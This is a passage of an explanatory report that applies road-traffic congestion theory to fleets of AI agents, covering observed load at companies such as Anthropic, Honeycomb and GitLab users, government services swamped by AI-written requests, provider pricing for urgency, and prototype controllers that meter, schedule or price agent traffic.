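Fleets of agents could fill spare capacity much faster than drivers do, because an operator can start a hundred more agents in seconds and an agent can use spare quota to try more solutions. A faster server or a better cache may therefore shorten queues only briefly unless a price or a limit stays in place. This is an inference from road traffic, and the extra work the agents do might well be worthwhile.

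### Navigation apps and the price of anarchy in cities

Navigation apps guide millions of drivers, but their effect on total delay is harder to measure than that of a toll, because they spread gradually and no city is without them to serve as a comparison. Towns can, however, observe traffic on streets that used to be quiet. In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, a small town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 side streets to non-residents during rush hours because apps were sending commuters through them. The closure shows that local people noticed a problem, but not whether the commuters or the region as a whole lost time.

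Researchers rely on models to estimate the wider effect. In 2016, Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen modelled Los Angeles with two groups of drivers, app users who knew every road and others who knew little about the small ones. As the share of app users grew, average travel time and the total distance driven fell, but more traffic passed through the towns beside the highways. Guidance can therefore help drivers overall while harming people who live along the new routes. The model assumes that app users find the fastest route and that its road formula is right, and nobody can check its total against a Los Angeles without apps.

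Guidance meant to reduce total delay is even harder to test on the road. The service would have to send some drivers on slower routes, and enough of them would have to comply for the effect to be measurable. The Minnesota study provides no evidence on this, because the message signs stayed on in both periods. Estimates of the potential benefit therefore also come from models, using the price of anarchy.

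In 2008, Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong calculated the user equilibrium and the system optimum for different volumes of traffic between one pair of places in each of Boston, New York and London. The two hardly differed in light traffic, but at some volumes drivers who chose their own routes spent up to 30% more time than necessary. The researchers also found streets whose closure would speed up traffic, which is the Braess paradox. Thousands of trips cross one another in a real rush hour, so the figure for one pair of places may not apply to it.

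In 2016, Serdar Çolak, Antonio Lima and Marta González used billions of mobile phone records to estimate who travels where in the morning peak in five cities, including Boston, Lisbon and Rio de Janeiro, and then simulated different routes for the same trips. Drivers saved the group substantial time even when they gave only moderate weight to the delay they caused others. The study based demand on observed data but simulated the routes and the savings.

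Both calculations keep the number of trips fixed and use delay formulas in which traffic never blocks the road for other traffic. In Minnesota and New York, however, some trips disappeared when conditions or prices changed, and Minnesota's freeways carried less traffic when the meters were off. The price of anarchy in these models measures only what better routes could save, not the losses from letting too many cars in at once. When an operator's servers are all near saturation, choosing better among them may gain little until the operator also limits how many agents enter.

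## What has been observed in working agent deployments

Companies that run large fleets of agents publish much less about congestion than road authorities do. In the fullest account so far, Anthropic (2026) described in October how merges by its coding agents outgrew the system that stores its code.

### Source control at Anthropic

Anthropic, which keeps its code in one very large repository, reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure looks like a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the accompanying chart, in which weekday merges began the year near 1,000 and reached about 3,000 in late May and about 17,000 in early September. The highest day, 9 September, had 30,401. Ordinary weekday merges therefore grew about sixfold from late May to early September.

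Much of the load came from copying code out of the repository, because a test machine needs its own copy, called a checkout, before it can run an automatic test. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) quotes the company's figures of about 25 million checkouts a day for tests alone, each over 25 gigabytes even when compressed. Fetching every copy in full would have moved over 600 petabytes a day. Dividing checkouts by merges gives roughly 800 to 1,500 copies per merged change, so counting agents, or even merges, would badly understate the load from checkouts.

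Anthropic was using git, the standard version control tool, which gives every user a complete copy of the project and its history so that they can work offline. The company first added capacity in the usual way, by running internal copies of the repository known as mirrors, with several hundred at the peak. The mirrors helped for a while but became harder to operate as merges increased, presumably because every mirror has to take in every merge. Better routing among the mirrors wouldn't have removed that work.

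A team of seven then built a replacement, Scion, and moved the company onto it in five months. Agents are always online, so Scion doesn't need to give each of them a self-contained copy. It uses 200 times less processor power and memory than the mirrors did. Checkouts take seconds instead of minutes, which freed a quarter of the processor capacity used for testing. Anthropic solved its problem by reducing the computing work per request. This raises an endpoint's capacity without adding servers or rerouting agents, much as smaller cars would let a road carry more traffic.

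Anthropic also says that demand for merging code is "practically infinite" and that each bottleneck it removes immediately brings more code. That would be induced demand, as seen on new highways, but within weeks. The timing fits only loosely. The new review tool that came with Scion had taken over nearly all merges by mid-July, and the steepest growth followed in August. But Anthropic also released stronger models in June and July, and Willison guesses these were a key factor. Better agents would have written more code on the old system too, until it became congested.

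The queue may also have moved to human reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as a constraint at Anthropic. If a change takes an hour to write and an hour to review, agents that write it in a minute only cut the total from 120 minutes to 61.

### Other companies' repositories

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had congestion in which the choice of server mattered more. One fetch from a large repository could take several seconds of processor time, and at peak, hundreds of test jobs fetched at once from the same few servers. Datadog tried more servers, bigger servers and separate servers for different repositories, but each fix helped for only a week or two before the tests slowed down or stopped again, sometimes for hours.

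Suppose 300 jobs each need three seconds of processor time, and all of them go to three servers with 16 cores each. The last job finishes after about 19 seconds. Buying 30 more servers doesn't change that if the jobs still go to the same three. Extra capacity helps only if the router sends traffic to it. Datadog doesn't say that agents caused its growth, so this is evidence about a type of endpoint that agents use rather than about agents.

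The data company Databricks has had to build safety nets against agents that leave their copies of a repository in a state that makes git extremely slow, according to *An outsider’s perspective on Scion and Mononoke* by typesanitizer, who works on source control at the company. The same post notes that part of Scion's design comes from Mononoke, the server that Meta developed for its own code. By 2017, Meta, then called Facebook, had already encountered one form of merge congestion among human engineers. In git, an engineer whose colleague merges first has to update and try again, so Facebook had the server do the updating. Under git's rule, at Anthropic's peak of one merge every three seconds, anyone who needed longer than that to update might never manage to merge.

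The software company Honeycomb reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that merges on its busiest weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026, mostly with code that AI had helped write. Incidents, or failures that engineers had to deal with, rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Merges had grown about 2.5-fold, so incidents first grew more slowly than merges and then slightly faster. Honeycomb concludes that incidents grow roughly in proportion to changes. It also reports strain on the teams that absorbed this growth, a kind of congestion that server queues wouldn't show.

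Honeycomb cautions against reading too much into these numbers, because it hired people and reorganised its work during the same period, and some of the AI-written code replaced code that people would have written anyway. Its record of which changes involved AI is also incomplete. One of its heaviest Claude Code users used 199 million tokens in 30 days without leaving any trace of AI in the code history.

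The growth was very uneven. The median engineer's merges rose by about 45%, while the busiest engineer in a given week went from 3 to 6 times the earlier median to 8 to 12 times. Only about half of March's twelve busiest engineers were still in the top twelve in April, so an operator that set individual limits based on last month's heavy users would miss many of this month's.

### Twenty idle agents and a rate limit

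Incomplete records can also lead an operator to steer the wrong traffic. PHP Boy Scout's *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (2026) describes a developer who ran more than twenty agent sessions on one account at GitLab, a code-hosting service, and kept getting errors for sending too many requests. GitLab had just introduced limits for free accounts, including one on requests per minute. The developer blamed the agents and began to give each type of agent its own account.

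The next morning the errors came back, although the agents had been idle all night. The developer asked the coordinating agent to find the cause. Each GitLab reply includes the number of requests GitLab has counted in the current window, so the agent checked that number every ten seconds. It also monitored the connections of the server where the agents ran and logged which programs on the developer's own computer were contacting GitLab.

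The only requests from the agents' server came from the measurement itself, which used about 6% of the allowance. The machines that run automatic tests contacted GitLab constantly, but under separate credentials that didn't count toward the limit. The counter then rose by 69 requests within ten seconds. A second burst about eight minutes later added 36 more, which took the count to 130 and triggered the error. Both times, the developer was opening several proposed changes in a browser to review them. Each page sends an estimated 25 to 35 requests as it loads, so opening four could use up the limit of 100 requests a minute given in the error message.

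Pausing half of the agents would not have helped that morning. The trace doesn't cover the previous afternoon, when the agents were working, so it can't show whether they caused congestion then. They did contribute to the morning's burst, because their many small changes arrive in groups of three or four and the developer opens them all at once. Metering the agents' own requests would have missed this load, but limiting how many changes each agent may have waiting for review would have reduced it.

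An hourly total would have hidden the cause too, because a few seconds of clicking caused the trouble. To choose an instrument, an operator needs counts for each source at intervals shorter than the limit's window. The measurement also has to use little of the allowance, since ten monitors like this one would have taken 60% of it.

### Government services with no common controller

An operator can trace its own agents, but many endpoints, such as GitHub, serve agents from thousands of unconnected owners. Claude Code alone makes 2.6 million public commits (saved changes) a week on GitHub, or 4.5% of the total, and The Next Web quotes an executive saying that GitHub is "pushing incredibly hard" on capacity. Government offices are in a similar position, but most can't add capacity nearly as fast.

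*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for government offices where the public's use of AI had caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. For each combination of 12 countries and 13 areas of government, a language model with web access proposed candidates, 2,288 in total. Models then researched and reviewed each candidate, and a person checked the result. A case counted only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had visibly changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. The search found 84 such cases in 11 countries.

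Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. Some German social courts, for example, attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI. But only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much AI contributed, but they argue that if AI were not the cause, many officials must have made the same mistake independently. Their judgements may not be independent, though, because officials read the same news and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog. The search could also have missed many surges that nobody publicly linked to AI.

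Autonomous agents played little part. In 87% of cases, people used language models to write text with little effort, and nearly always submitted it by hand. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. Some letters to the German courts were over 4,000 pages long.

Even a moderate surge can overwhelm an office that runs close to capacity. For example, if a court can close 1,000 cases a month and receives 900, a 55% rise brings 1,395 a month, and the backlog grows by 395 a month. After a year, a new claimant waits nearly five months. Each claimant gains from filing but bears almost none of the delay that their filing adds, like a driver who joins a crowded road.

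Governments responded in a little over half of the cases, mostly with small measures.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making requests harder or more expensive | 14 | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy |
| Changing the service | 13 | South Korea introduced a way to check that case numbers are genuine |
| Using AI to process requests | 21 | British planning offices used it to analyse large numbers of comments |

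The first group contains the equivalents of tolls and metering. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and a cap on requests per person would be a form of metering. These measures are quick and have worked in earlier surges, though Schmitz and colleagues didn't measure their effect in these cases. The main drawback is that fees and in-person appointments most deter poorer people and those less used to computers. A fee per request also doesn't discourage long letters, since a 4,000-page letter costs the sender no more than a two-page one. A cap per person requires the office to know who is asking, so Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks for the most exposed services.

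Other ways of rationing don't charge anyone. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from a British civic-technology charity, gives two examples. The UK's information regulator handles complaints with wider public benefit first, and the British Academy, which funds research, uses a partial lottery among applications that score above a cutoff. Once applicants are safely above the cutoff, further polishing doesn't improve their chances, which should weaken the incentive to have an AI model make an application longer. mySociety also runs a site that publishes the answers to information requests, so the next person with the same question doesn't need to ask, much as a cache on a model server avoids repeated work.

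### What model providers charge for urgency

Model providers can use prices to manage demand more freely than a court can. In April 2024 OpenAI began offering half-price processing to customers willing to wait up to 24 hours, and Anthropic launched a similar offer that October. In 2025 OpenAI added a slower service at half price and a priority service that cost about twice the standard rate for its GPT-5 model. For part of that year the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut its prices overnight in China (16:30 to 00:30 UTC) by 50% or 75%, depending on the model.

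Like New York's congestion charge, DeepSeek's discount switched between two price levels at fixed times. The other offers sort customers by urgency. In the pricing theory, a client could gain by calling every job urgent, but under these offers a client that does so pays double. The 24-hour service also lets the provider assign each job a time to run, much like the assigned slots on the overnight test server.

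Unlike a marginal-cost toll, these prices don't change with congestion. By the textbook queue formula, a server that can handle 100 requests a minute and receives 50 needs a toll worth 1.2 seconds of waiting per request. At 90 requests a minute, the right toll is worth 54 seconds, 45 times as much. A priority price fixed at twice the standard rate is probably too high on a quiet night and far too low on a busy afternoon. One advantage of a discount over a toll is that customers who wait keep part of the saving.

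Agents can't make much use of the 24-hour discount, because an agent needs each reply before it can send the next request. A task with nine model calls, about the average in the trace of Zhu and colleagues, could take nine days if every call took the full 24 hours. The discount suits large sets of independent requests, such as classifying a million documents. For agents, a provider could instead spread out the load by selling a delayed start, where the task begins at any time during the night and then runs at normal speed.

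### Records that nobody has published

No case in this section includes a record of how long requests waited. Anthropic and Honeycomb published merge counts, which measure completed work. Such counts can be the same under light load and congestion, which is why ramp-meter engineers measure occupancy instead. The weekly token volumes that He and colleagues cite don't show whether the busiest minute had twice the average load or twenty times.

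Data on refusals and retries are also missing, though they would show whether agents herd outside the laboratory. If many agents from one fleet left a crowded endpoint together and collided again on the next, a log of refusals would show bursts a few seconds apart. GitLab's counter recorded similar bursts, but they came from one person using a browser. Detailed timings are available for the eleven-agent failure and the tests of overflowing caches, but those were experiments on single accounts or servers.

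A useful public record would need to show only when the agent sent each request, when processing began, which endpoint received it, whether the endpoint rejected it, whether it was a retry, and an anonymous code for the owner. With these, researchers could estimate real latency functions and calculate how far a fleet is from its system optimum. Providers have commercial reasons to keep this data private, since it would reveal their capacity and how close they run to it.

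Companies may also already have logs of something like Minnesota's ramp-meter shutdown. In late July 2026, merges at Anthropic fell from 6,000–8,000 on a weekday to below 1,000 a day, during a week marked as quiet on its chart. Honeycomb stopped merges for parts of May. Comparing test and checkout times from those periods with the weeks around them would show how much of an agent's normal wait is due to congestion, but neither company has published those times.

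## Prototypes that meter, schedule or price agent traffic

Companies rarely publish how long their agents wait, but researchers who build traffic controllers have to measure it, usually on a few servers or in simulation. Their prototypes limit how many agents enter, choose where each request goes, or decide which agent an endpoint serves next.

### More agents, less work

*CONCUR* limits how many agents may use a model server at once. It is designed for batch work, where many agents work through a set of tasks and only the total time matters. In a trace of agents running on the open model DeepSeek-V3, the conversations were short at first and shared their opening text, so the hit rate (the share of needed text that the server found in its cache) was nearly 90%. As the conversations grew, the server began discarding the cached text of agents that were waiting for tools. For over 90% of the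 run, the cache was almost full but the hit rate was low. Recomputing discarded text took 49.1% of the total time, and adding agents in this phase lowered throughput.

The controller sits between the agents and the server. At each reading it does one of three things:

- if the cache is less than 20% full, it allows two more agents;
- if the cache is more than 50% full and the hit rate is below 20%, it halves the number allowed;
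- otherwise it changes nothing.

Here is a made-up run that starts with eight agents.

| Cache in use | Hit rate | Agents allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 90% | 10 |
| 17% | 90% | 12 |
| 45% | 88% | 12 |
| 90% | 60% | 12 |
| 95% | 15% | 6 |
| 48% | 70% | 6 |
| 18% | 85% | 8 |

A full cache alone doesn't trigger a cut, as the fourth reading shows, because it can still answer most lookups. At the fifth reading, six agents have to pause. They stop between steps and keep their conversations, so they lose time but no work. The rule is a version of additive increase, multiplicative decrease, which computers use to share Internet links. A ramp meter running ALINEA corrects in proportion to the error in both directions, whereas this rule makes small increases and large cuts. It does so because leaving some cache unused wastes little, while the computation needed to reprocess an agent's conversation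 over and over rises roughly with the square of its length.

The test compared four ways of running the same batch on SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The times are in seconds.

| Model, batch size and processors | No control | Fixed cap on requests | Larger cache in main memory | Adaptive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 256, 8 GPUs | 1,480 | 2,049 | 976 | 362 |
| Qwen3-32B, 256, 2 GPUs | 2,527 | 1,383 | 1,112 | 846 |
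| DeepSeek-V3, 32, 16 GPUs | 1,226 | 1,367 | 2,277 | 1,018 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 40, 16 GPUs | 3,877 | 2,903 | 2,320 | 2,043 |

The largest speedups over no control were 4.09 times on Qwen and 1.90 times on DeepSeek. The gains over the best alternative in each row were smaller, and in the last row the controller was only 14% faster than the larger cache. The larger cache kept hit rates above 96% on DeepSeek but sometimes slowed the run, because copying text back from main memory moved the queue to the connection to the processors.

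The run time depends heavily on the thresholds. On Qwen with eight GPUs, lowering the 20% cache threshold to 10% increased the time from 362 to 2,894 seconds, about twice as long as with no control. Raising the 50% threshold to 80% increased it to 1,898 seconds. The experiments used one setting for all models, which is reassuring, but that setting appears to have been picked on one of the workloads in the table, so a new workload might gain less.

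### A burst that outlives its cause

The cache recovers as a batch of agents finishes, but a service that receives new agents all day may never recover. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, replayed 216 recorded agent sessions on a server that received 3.3 new sessions a minute. At that rate, the server used about a twelfth of its capacity for reading prompts and began to answer in 0.2 seconds. They then doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes. An hour after the surge ended, the server still took about a minute to begin an answer, and its cache hit rate had fallen from 95% to 27%. Useful output in that hour was 17 sessions, compared with 138 without the surge. A 33% surge did no lasting harm.

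The server stayed slow because slow answers keep sessions open. Open sessions compete for the cache, and the resulting misses slow every answer further while new sessions keep arriving. In a separate run, Lu and colleagues ended all the sessions that the burst had added, and service recovered within two minutes, which is good evidence that the leftover sessions sustain the slowdown.

City traffic has the same kind of curve. In the earlier example, where 20,000 cars enter a district each hour, the district fills up once the number of cars inside passes a tipping point of 20,000. Valse and Jannesari (2026), in *Inside the Trap*, located the equivalent point for a model server by adding bursts of different sizes to the same steady load. Bursts of 25 and 40 sessions did no lasting harm, bursts of 60 and 100 trapped the server every time, and a burst of 50 trapped it in one run out of three.

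A server with a useless cache can still recompute every conversation, so its output drops to a low level but not to zero, whereas a gridlocked district completes no trips. In Valse and Jannesari's workload, a session needed about 16 times as much prompt processing when every step missed the cache. Because the server still completes some work, it can recover without intervention if arrivals drop below the rate it can handle without a cache.

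A server's state also depends on its past. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, hit rates stayed low after a collapse, even at loads that had been harmless before it. Two servers with the same number of open sessions can therefore run at very different speeds, whereas the Yokohama curve gave roughly one speed for each density of cars.

A car also stays the same size throughout its trip, but a language-model request keeps taking more memory. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* that classic work on tolls and admission usually leaves out this growth, treating a job's needs as fixed once it has entered. In the surge experiment, the sessions' median prompt had 25,600 tokens, one in ten had over 77,000, and the cache held 1.09 million. Twenty agents at the median length would fill about half the cache. If all twenty grew to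 77,000 tokens, they would need 141% of it, even with no new agents admitted.

Valse and Jannesari tested ways out of the trap, using synthetic sessions and small models on single processors. In five paired experiments, a burst of 200 sessions left the server with no cache hits for the rest of the run in all 30 runs. The same load without the burst caused no trouble. Capping open sessions near the number that gave the highest measured throughput prevented the trap in all 30 runs that used a cap.

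Rescuing a server that was already trapped was harder. Refusing all new sessions for ten minutes didn't help. Refusing them for an hour did, but turned away more than 350 sessions. A cap that paused most of the sessions already on the server, then let them resume in turn, rescued all nine servers without refusing any sessions, though paused sessions waited six to ten minutes on average. The servers stayed healthy after the cap was lifted.

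An operator who reduced arrivals to match the server's current output would probably cut too little. A trapped server mainly finishes short sessions, so its hourly completions make its capacity look higher than it is. When Valse and Jannesari cut arrivals to just under the observed completion rate, all three runs stayed trapped.

Their fixed cap worked well, but in *CONCUR*, runs with fixed limits took 1.5 to 2.9 times as long as runs with the adaptive rule. The workloads probably explain the difference. A batch starts all its agents together, so they grow together and the right limit falls during the run. When sessions arrive steadily, old and new ones overlap, so their average size changes little.

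Lu and colleagues built BASIN, a controller that admits sessions according to their expected peak memory use. It gives each session a fixed place in line, borrows idle memory from the machines that write the answers, and refuses sessions when excess demand persists. On real hardware, a simpler version that ordered sessions by arrival time delivered 1.20 to 1.70 times the useful output of the best competing scheduler. The full version, which predicts each session's size, has run only in simulation, where it escaped the trap in surges of three to six times the normal load while refusing at most 2.2% of sessions.

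### Eleven agents on one account

An agent's owner usually can't see the provider's cache and learns of congestion only from slow answers and errors. Agyemang and colleagues designed HiveMind to work with this limited information after three of their eleven coding agents failed. Two lost their connection and the third received a gateway error. Together the three wasted about 15 minutes, although the account had enough quota to serve all eleven agents in turn. The other eight survived because their requests happened to be spread out.

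HiveMind is a small program on the developer's own machine. Agents send their requests to it instead of to the provider, and need no changes. It does five things that Agyemang and colleagues compare to the work of an operating system, and adds automatic retries:

- It caps the number of requests in progress, by default at five for Anthropic's service.
- It tracks the remaining quota from the provider's replies and holds requests back before the quota runs out.
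- It raises the cap by half a request at a time while answers arrive quickly, and halves it when they slow down or fail. If half of the last 20 requests fail, it stops sending for ten seconds and then tries a single request.
- It gives each agent a token budget, and saves the agent's state before stopping one that exceeds it.
- It serves urgent tasks first, then those expected to use the fewest tokens.
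- It repeats failed requests after a growing, partly random delay, so that the agent notices only a slow reply.

The main tests used simulated agents and a simulated provider that refused requests above a rate limit and, in some cases, failed at random.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents failing without HiveMind | Agents failing with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
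| 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 72.7% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |

When agents competed for the limit, HiveMind cut failures from 72–100% to 0–18%. The comparison makes HiveMind look better than it should, because the simulated agents without it gave up at the first error, while many real agents retry by themselves. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would all return at once. This is plausible, but they didn't test agents that wait a random time before retrying, as OpenAI advises.

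To find out which part mattered most, they repeated the eleven-agent test with parts switched off.

| Version of HiveMind | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0 |
| Without the cap on requests in progress | 0 |
| Without adjusting the cap | 1 |
| Without retries | 7 |
| Only the cap on requests in progress | 9 |

Retrying was clearly the most important part, and capping alone was no better than having no controller. This is partly because of the test chosen. In the eleven-agent scenario, 13% of requests failed at random, even when few were in progress, and metering can't prevent such errors. An agent that makes ten calls and gives up at the first error would finish only a quarter of the time. The researchers didn't run the same comparison in the scenarios without random errors, where metering might have helped more. Small differences in the table also mean little, since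 the complete version lost two agents in the main test and none here.

Runs took longer with HiveMind because it spread requests out to stay within the provider's rate limit. Runs without it ended quickly, mostly because the agents had failed. Some of the extra time is unavoidable, since fifty agents making ten calls each need about ten minutes under a limit of 50 calls a minute. On two local model servers, none of ten agents failed with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue surplus requests instead of refusing them.

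Released software already uses a similar rule. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA tool that generates training data by making many model calls. When a provider refuses a request for exceeding its limit, the tool waits as long as the provider specifies, cuts its number of parallel requests by a fraction and raises it again after a run of successes. Retries after other errors are subject to the same limit on parallel requests, so they can't add to an overload. Greco and colleagues give no measurements of this part of the tool.

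### A congestion price in the model fee

*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (Guo, Jasin and Lin, 2026) adds a congestion price to each model's fee, so that a router choosing between models accounts for how its choice affects the rest of the fleet. The routers sort jobs into two classes, such as safe and unsafe prompts. A router can classify a job immediately or query one model after another, updating its estimate of the right class after each answer.

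Suppose a model can handle μ requests a minute and receives Λ, and each minute that a job spends waiting or being served costs the organisation h. The price of one more request is then

h × μ / (μ − Λ)².

This cost is the sum of h/(μ − Λ) for the new request's own time and hΛ/(μ − Λ)² for the delay it causes others. A marginal-cost toll would charge only for the delay to others, but here one organisation bears both costs, and no money changes hands.

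Suppose a model can handle 100 requests a minute and charges one cent per request, and a second of waiting costs a tenth of a cent. At 50 requests a minute, one more request adds 2.4 seconds in total across all requests, so the router treats the model as costing 1.24 cents. At 90 requests a minute, one more adds 60 seconds, and the effective cost is 7 cents.

The router then compares the price with the value of the answer, for which Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit. Suppose a wrong decision costs a dollar and a model is right 85% of the time, whichever class is correct. If the router has no idea which class is correct, asking the model is worth at most 35 cents. If it is already 90% sure, the limit is 10 cents. As a model gets busier and its price rises, the router therefore first stops consulting it on easy jobs, where the router is already fairly sure.

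Routes depend on prices, and prices depend on the loads those routes create, so an operator has to find prices that are consistent with the traffic they produce. The problem is convex, and although several sets of routes may be equally good, they all put the same load on each model.

Guo and colleagues compared their method with two simpler routers that also choose the next model based on earlier answers. One considered only fees and errors, and the other added each model's processing time but ignored queues. The table shows how much their method reduced total cost, which combines errors, fees and time.

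| Numerical test | Saving against fees only | Saving against fees and processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised models, two kinds of job, average | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Specialised models, two kinds of job, largest | 24.7% | 24.4% |
| Two kinds of job sharing an accurate model, busiest case | 71.3% | 15.0% |
| Identical models, two kinds of job, busy | 19.5% | 2.4% |

When the models are identical, the only decision is how often to query them, and charging for processing time works nearly as well as congestion pricing. Queues matter more when jobs have different alternatives. In the third row, the busiest server under the processing-time rule was only 64% occupied, so congestion pricing can help well before a server is full. One kind of job used the accurate model 51% of the time when the system was quiet and 21% when it was busy, which left capacity for the other kind, although the number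 of jobs of the first kind hadn't changed.

These results come from calculations, not tests on real models or servers. The calculations assume that a server's capacity doesn't change with its load, so they leave out the collapse in capacity when a cache overfills, and a price based on this formula could be far too low near that point. The prices also follow average traffic, not the current queue, so they can't respond to a burst. Guo and colleagues limit the method to models on an organisation's own or dedicated servers, because delays on a public service also depend on other customers.

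*Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) models public providers that each set a price per token to maximise their own profit, while users respond to price, network delay and congestion. A provider's price may rise when its server is busy, but it is not tied to the delay that one more request causes.

*Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a router that combines these ideas with the price of anarchy. It defines each model's "latency" as its prediction error plus its congestion, so an accurate, crowded model can have as high a latency as a weaker idle one. The models sit on parallel paths, and a controller fixes part of the traffic, as in the Stackelberg routing described earlier. This keeps the total latency under self-chosen routes within a constant multiple of the lowest possible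 total. The router then combines the models' answers, using weights meant to keep one overconfident model from deciding the result.

The guarantee would be useful for model servers only if its constant stayed small when delay climbs steeply near capacity. When delay grows linearly with load, total cost on parallel links is already at most 4/3 of the optimum without a controller. A bound on total cost also doesn't show how much time or accuracy a working fleet would gain. Measuring that would require running the router under real load.

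### Robots that detour around crowds

Warehouse robots are the agents here most like cars, since they move through space and block one another. They belong to one operator, who can assign each of them a route. In *Flexibility-Based Traffic Flow Optimisation in Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) plan routes for thousands of simulated robots that receive a new destination each time they reach their current one.

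Their method builds on earlier work that adapted the traffic assignment problem, in which road planners divide trips among routes. The planner keeps a map of how many robots it expects on each square and in each direction. Moving from square u to square v costs one step plus a congestion charge:

(robots expected from u to v + 1) × (robots expected from v to u) + half of all robots expected at v,

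rounded down. With one robot expected in the same direction, two in the opposite direction and four passing through v, the charge is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The planner would accept a detour of up to six extra empty steps to avoid that move. Head-on meetings cost the most because neither robot can pass.

The earlier method assigned each robot one path and assumed the robot would follow it. But robots often leave their paths because a simple local rule moves them step by step and makes low-priority robots yield. Lin and colleagues therefore find all the equally good paths for a robot and divide its expected traffic among them. The planner adds this expected traffic to the map before it plans for the next robot. The result guides the robots, while the local rule still determines each move and prevents collisions.

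On a warehouse map with 38,589 open squares, 14,000 robots completed about three times as many tasks with this guidance as with the local rule alone. On a small sorting-centre map, the guidance nearly doubled the number of completed tasks. The largest tests had 16,000 robots. On the large map, the planner could estimate congestion for all the robots from the expected routes of a random 30% of them. An operator of software agents might also be able to measure only a sample. When the earlier method had a second per step to refine its routes, it finished about as many tasks as the new method did without refinement, but it took about twice the computing time.

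The gains were measured in simulation, and part of the advantage comes from central control. Every robot uses the same map, and none has a client who would object to a detour. The method also depends on knowing where each robot is going, whereas a coding agent doesn't know at the start which tools it will call or how often.

### The shortest job first

When several agents reach the same server at the same time, the server still has to run their jobs in some order. Suppose one job takes ten minutes and two others take one minute each. If the long job goes first, the three finish after 10, 11 and 12 minutes, an average of 11. If the short jobs go first, they finish after 1, 2 and 12 minutes, an average of 5, and the long job finishes only two minutes later. This is difficult to do with agents because nobody knows in advance how long a job will take.

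*Maestro* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) predicts the length of an agent's output from the agent's role, its position in the workflow and the text it has received. An agent about to call a tool, for example, usually writes a short instruction. Maestro serves the jobs with the least remaining work first and interrupts background jobs only between model calls. Jobs that have waited a long time gradually move up the queue, so a stream of short jobs can't block them forever.

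Maestro also chooses among clusters of servers. If a nearby cluster hasn't loaded the right model, loading it may take tens of seconds, while sending the request to a distant cluster adds at most a few hundred milliseconds. Maestro therefore weighs network distance against the expected queue and the time needed to get the model ready.

Wang and colleagues replayed a record of 46,769 jobs in simulation. Under the heaviest load in their main comparison, Maestro met 73.6% of deadlines, while serving the earliest deadline first met 50.0%. Serving jobs in order of arrival met fewer than 10% under heavy loads. Interactive jobs spent 84.8% less time queueing with Maestro than with the earliest-deadline rule. In a separate test at extreme load on five servers, interactive jobs queued for 2 milliseconds when Maestro could interrupt background jobs and for 11 seconds when it couldn't, although the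 two versions met nearly the same share of deadlines.

### Roads, packet networks and operating systems

Each of these prototypes uses ideas from an older field. The congestion price and the warehouse routes come from road traffic, the rule of increasing gradually and cutting by half comes from packet networks, and most of HiveMind's parts come from operating systems.

Road theory is most useful when several endpoints can do the same work and agents or their owners choose among them. It shows when those choices will produce a worse overall result than the best possible one, and how large a charge would close the gap. It also applies when the agents belong to different owners, a case operating systems are not designed for. It is less useful once an agent has begun a task, because moving the agent to another server can require processing its whole conversation again. Road theory is therefore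 best applied when a task starts, and again only if the chosen server becomes much slower than the alternatives.

The case for packet networks begins with a collapse much like the one Lu and colleagues produced. In October 1986, the speed of the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers were resending data that the network had lost or merely delayed, which added to the overload. Congestion similarly creates more work for a server that recomputes discarded text, whereas cars in a jam block one another but make no extra trips.

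Packet networks also had to manage without a central controller, and their rule needs only signals that each sender can observe. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain showed in 1989 that it also divides capacity fairly evenly. Suppose two clients share an endpoint that can take 40 requests at a time, and one sends 30 while the other sends 10. At the limit, both halve their requests, to 15 and 5, and then add one at a time until they reach the limit again at 25 and 15. The next cycle takes them to 22.5 and 17.5. Each cycle halves the gap, and neither client needs any information about the other.

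However, the rule divides capacity among senders without considering their needs. Greco and colleagues note that each running copy of their tool adjusts its own limit, so an operator running many copies has to cap the total separately. With 32 copies and a ceiling of 32 requests each, a shared endpoint could receive 1,024 requests at once. An agent that gives up after a refusal also loses far more than a computer that loses a packet, because the computer can resend it. These limits therefore work best when they pause agents between steps. They are suited to controlling the rate of entry, especially where a client can't see inside the provider's system.

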